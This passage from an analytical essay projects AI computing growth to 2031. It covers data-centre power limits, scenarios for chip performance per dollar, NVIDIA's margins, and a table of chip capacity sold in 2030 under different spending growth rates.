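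Getting enough power in one place is harder. If the power of leading clusters kept doubling every year from the 300 megawatts of Colossus in early 2025, the largest would need 19 gigawatts in 2031, about 4% of average American electricity use. New grid connections and large transformers can take years to arrive. Companies can build their own gas-fired plants, which adds cost, or spread a training run over several sites, which slows communication.

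### Two projections for performance per dollar

If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, it will be 7.3 times as high after five years (1.49⁵). At 25% a year, it will be 3.1 times as high (1.25⁵). Without tensor cores, NVIDIA's record shows growth of 20% a year, which would give a factor of 2.5 over the same period.

The slow projection therefore requires only slightly more than the ordinary progress of the past decade. Cheaper chips could supply the difference, which is a factor of 1.2. NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, and if competition reduced that share to 70%, prices would fall enough to make up the difference. Growth could still fall short of 25%, because TSMC's planned gains in density are smaller than those of the past decade and memory could stay expensive.

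The fast projection requires another factor of 2.9 on top of ordinary progress. If NVIDIA's share of the price fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve, providing a factor of two. The remaining 1.45 would have to come from a new one-time improvement, a steep fall in memory prices, or a large shift to chips that companies such as Google make for themselves at cost. This is possible, but several things would have to go well at once.

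For work at a fixed number format, 25% is therefore the better central guess. Companies that have not yet switched from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could do considerably better for a few years. Past forecasters who expected progress to stop often failed to foresee a way around the obstacle, so growth could also be faster for reasons nobody has announced.

The supply of computation depends even more on spending. The table shows the capacity of the AI chips sold in 2030 relative to those sold in 2025. In the first row, spending keeps growing at about the rate it did between 2024 and 2025.

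| Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030, in 2025 dollars | Capacity sold at 49% a year | Capacity sold at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.1 trillion | 77× | 32× |
| 20% | $490 billion | 18× | 7.6× |
| 0% | $196 billion | 7.3× | 3.1× |

If sales of computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, they would rise 98-fold in five years. None of the combinations in the table reaches that. With spending growth of 20% and the slow projection, capacity sold would grow only 1.5-fold a year.

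There would probably not be enough electricity for the first row. The $196 billion that buyers spent in 2025 would have bought 4.7 million GB300s at $42,000 each. At 1,400 watts per chip, with chips using 40% of a data centre's power, the data centres would need about 16 gigawatts. If performance per watt rose only as fast as performance per dollar, data centres for the chips sold in 2030 alone would need more than ten times as much, or about a third of average American electricity use.

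Slower growth in chip sales would eventually slow the growth in computation used for the largest training runs, but not immediately, because companies could give those runs a bigger share of their chips. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a leading model in 2031 will use 11 times as much computation for its initial training as one in 2028. That is growth of about 2.2 times a year, compared with five times a year for the largest language models since 2020.
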